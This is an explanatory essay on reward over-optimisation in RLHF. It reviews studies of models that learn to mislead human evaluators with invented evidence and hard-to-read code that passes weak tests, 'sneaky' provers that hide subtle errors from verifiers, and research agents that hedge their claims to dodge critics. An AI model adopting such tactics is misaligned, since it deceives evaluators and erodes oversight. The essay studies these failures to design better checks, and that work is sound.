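A high score from a reward model doesn't prove that an output would fool a person. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's outputs fooled paid evaluators. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The researchers knew which answers and programs were correct.

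They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three rewards. For question answering, one reward came from a judge trained on public votes from Chatbot Arena, and another from a judge trained on people's assessments of similar arguments. For programming, the model earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

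The evaluators, 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval, points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
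| Judge trained for the task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Two easiest program tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, evaluators approved more of the models' outputs, but correctness barely changed. The evaluators were still making an effort, since they used the full three minutes for both sets of answers and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. The trained question-answering models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less often. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

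Chandna, Fluri and Carroll seriously challenge these numbers, which otherwise look like direct evidence for the worst case. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they reviewed the code and found what they call major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and dispute only whether these experiments demonstrate it.

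The evaluators' mistakes were real even if the training was faulty, so the study still shows that some outputs can fool attentive people who have a few minutes to judge them. It is poor evidence about whether ordinary training produces such outputs, or how often. One corrected experiment doesn't resolve this question for the other two.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity, using a kind of probe that had caught deliberately planted bad behaviour almost perfectly. The probe did little better than guessing on their own model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) interprets such a result as a failure to transfer between tasks, which leaves open whether a model represents its own fabrications internally. Developers can't yet rely on probes to replace a careful labeller.

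### Research papers as a current test

Research is hard to label because a paper can have working code, real experiments and a full bibliography without answering its question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) got unusually well-informed labels by taking the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, giving each to an AI agent, and having researchers who wrote the original papers review the results. They call this a shadow evaluation.

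One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how controllable they are. The other was how to detect when the data given to a tabular model differ from its training data. Each agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and further credit for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

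The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Each agent started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the human researchers', but dropped its most ambitious ones within ten hours after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on the detector tried a few signals without success, then argued that no useful signal existed. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, called this "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, run on the detector question with different software, failed in much the same ways.

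Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents fail. If agents produced an acceptable paper 30 per cent of the time, two attempts would both fail 49 per cent of the time (0.7²). The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They had no access to Anthropic's strongest model for this kind of work, and no human researcher attempted the same questions in six days for comparison.

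The cases show that an agent can complete the engineering of a research project without producing much of substance, but the resulting papers did not fool experts. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and one had no figures in its main text. The agents also don't seem to have been trying to deceive anyone. They gave up their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them, and the researchers found no significant reward hacking.

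Less informed reviewers might have been easier to fool, though. One automated reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents relied too heavily on its verdict. Ordinary peer review is also unreliable, as two NeurIPS committees assessing the same submissions disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer who used acceptances as labels would reward some papers that would fail a shadow evaluation, but two shadow evaluations required months of prior expertise and days of reviewing.

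### Waiting for the outcome

One response is to collect labels later, when the consequences of an answer are visible. *RLHS* (2025) proposes a version for chatbots that give advice. After a real or simulated user acts on the advice, a model simulates the outcome, such as whether a product the user bought meets their needs. The evaluator sees this outcome before rating the conversation, so the chatbot gains less by raising false hopes.

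Checking answers more deeply before labelling them has a similar purpose. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* observes that only checking can distinguish a sourced answer from one that merely looks sourced, and that preference pipelines skip this expensive step. A labeller who tried to find the "comparable retailers" would reject the shop answer that cites them.

Delayed labels can be very noisy. Suppose average order values recover within a month in 80 per cent of shops that receive a sound diagnosis and 60 per cent of shops that receive a hollow one. If a developer compares one shop of each kind, only the shop with the sound diagnosis recovers in 32 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.4), and only the shop with the hollow one in 12 per cent (0.6 × 0.2). In the other 56 per cent, both recover or neither does, so the pair is a tie. Among the pairs with a winner, 73 per cent of the labels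 are right. That rate is poor, but the errors come from luck, so more data can average them out.

Training on outcomes, however, would create a new way to look good. A model could learn to recommend a high minimum order, which raises the average order value within a month but drives customers away within a year. If a model simulates the outcome, advice may be rewarded just for sounding successful. Deeper checking can't correct faults that the check doesn't reveal, which is the same limit described for ties. Waiting for any practical length of time wouldn't expose the kind of failure that worries Demski, because it appears only after people have relied on the work.

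### Judges that must cite the flaw

A developer could require a judge to point to the flaw that decided its verdict. For the padded answer to the shop owner, the judge would have to quote a general statement and explain why it doesn't help the owner. A person can check one quoted flaw much faster than a whole report, and the developer can discard any verdict whose stated reason is false.

The research agents' automated reviews give this idea some support. They raised many of the same problems as the human experts, including hand-picked data and conclusions that went beyond the tests. But they listed the most damaging problems among many minor ones, and usually gave a "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. The agents' review process never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds, but since both papers were bad, this doesn't show whether the reviewer could recognise a good one.

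A judge can also learn to imitate good criticism. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports a case from Wahi (2026) in which changing a prompt raised the agreement between a system's stated reasons and the expected ones from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The system had copied the expected vocabulary but identified defects no more precisely than before. A developer should therefore test whether the quoted flaw exists and whether correcting it would change the verdict, and ignore how expert the explanation sounds.

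The trained model could learn to avoid the critic's objections without fixing the underlying problems. The research agents did something like this within a single project, without any training. When reviews criticized their methods, they narrowed their claims and added caveats but kept the weak design. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute described the resulting paper as "dense and heavily hedged". If training rewarded outputs that a judge couldn't fault, a model might learn to write claims so qualified and vague that they couldn't be wrong but wouldn't be useful either.

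### Writing for a weaker checker

Another approach trains a model to produce work that is easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested it on school mathematics with known answers. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller judge, the verifier, assesses them. Each round of training has three steps:

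1. The researchers train a verifier on right and wrong solutions, using the Bradley-Terry loss.
2. They train the prover in two roles set by its prompt. The helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that convince it.
3. They add the new solutions to the training data and train a fresh verifier, which now has more deceptive examples to learn from.

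The researchers compared the helpful prover with one trained only to get the right answer. The prover trained only for correctness became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People with 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately. After several rounds of the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the original model's, and many more of the helpful prover's solutions were correct. It was still less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

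The verifiers also became harder to fool. Newly trained sneaky provers generally needed more training to convince later verifiers of a wrong solution. This improvement depended on the verifier's size. Verifiers with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, but training became unstable when they were ten times smaller than that. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust.

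The game can also produce the kind of shortcut that affects ordinary preference pairs. A different reward gave worse results, and the researchers suspect that the two provers quickly adopted distinct styles, which a verifier could learn instead of correctness.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover's errors became subtler. In one late example, the only flaw was a wrong translation of the problem's words into an equation. People also became worse at spotting such errors, although this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The equivalent for the shop owner would be correct arithmetic on revenue before refunds when the question was about revenue after refunds. A model trained to be easy to check could learn to put its errors in steps that the checker takes for granted.

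A larger obstacle is the need for reference answers, which the researchers used to decide which solutions were correct, both when training the verifier and when rewarding the prover. They leave tasks without such answers, such as writing a business report or a research plan, to future work. For these, a developer would have to use human labels instead, and if hollow outputs fooled the labellers, the game would train both models on the wrong labels.

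### Relabelling what the judge overrated

The most direct response to over-optimisation is to keep correcting the judge. After each round of training, experts examine the highest-scoring outputs and relabel those the judge overrated, and the developer then trains a new judge with the corrected labels. This gives the new judge examples of the texts that the original training pairs lacked.

Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by extending their formula for reinforcement learning. If the developer divides the same total movement d into k rounds, the final gold score rises by β · d · ln k. Three rounds add 1.10βd, and nine add twice that. The estimate assumes α and β stay the same across rounds.

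*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) ran such rounds in simulation. Over-optimisation decreased as the judges improved, but the gains began to level off after three rounds, and the problem did not disappear. Restarting each round from the original language model was most robust because it discards what the model learned from earlier judges. However, it also left less room for optimisation.

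A gold judge supplied the labels in that simulation, so the labeller was never fooled. Real experts can be fooled, and relabelling then selects for the hollow outputs they miss. Suppose experts catch 90 per cent of obvious hollow outputs and 10 per cent of subtle ones, and that the model's hollow outputs in each new round have the same mix of obvious and subtle as those the experts missed in the previous round.

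| Round | Obvious, per 100 hollow outputs | Subtle, per 100 hollow outputs | Caught by the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 82% |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 3 | 10 | 90 | 18% |

The experts are equally skilled and careful in every round, but they catch fewer and fewer of the hollow outputs. A developer who counted only corrections could easily and wrongly conclude that the judge had improved. To check, the developer could plant outputs with known, subtle flaws among those the experts review. Perhaps a sneaky prover could write them in a field with checkable answers. If the experts miss most of the planted flaws, a falling number of corrections is no evidence that the model's work has improved.
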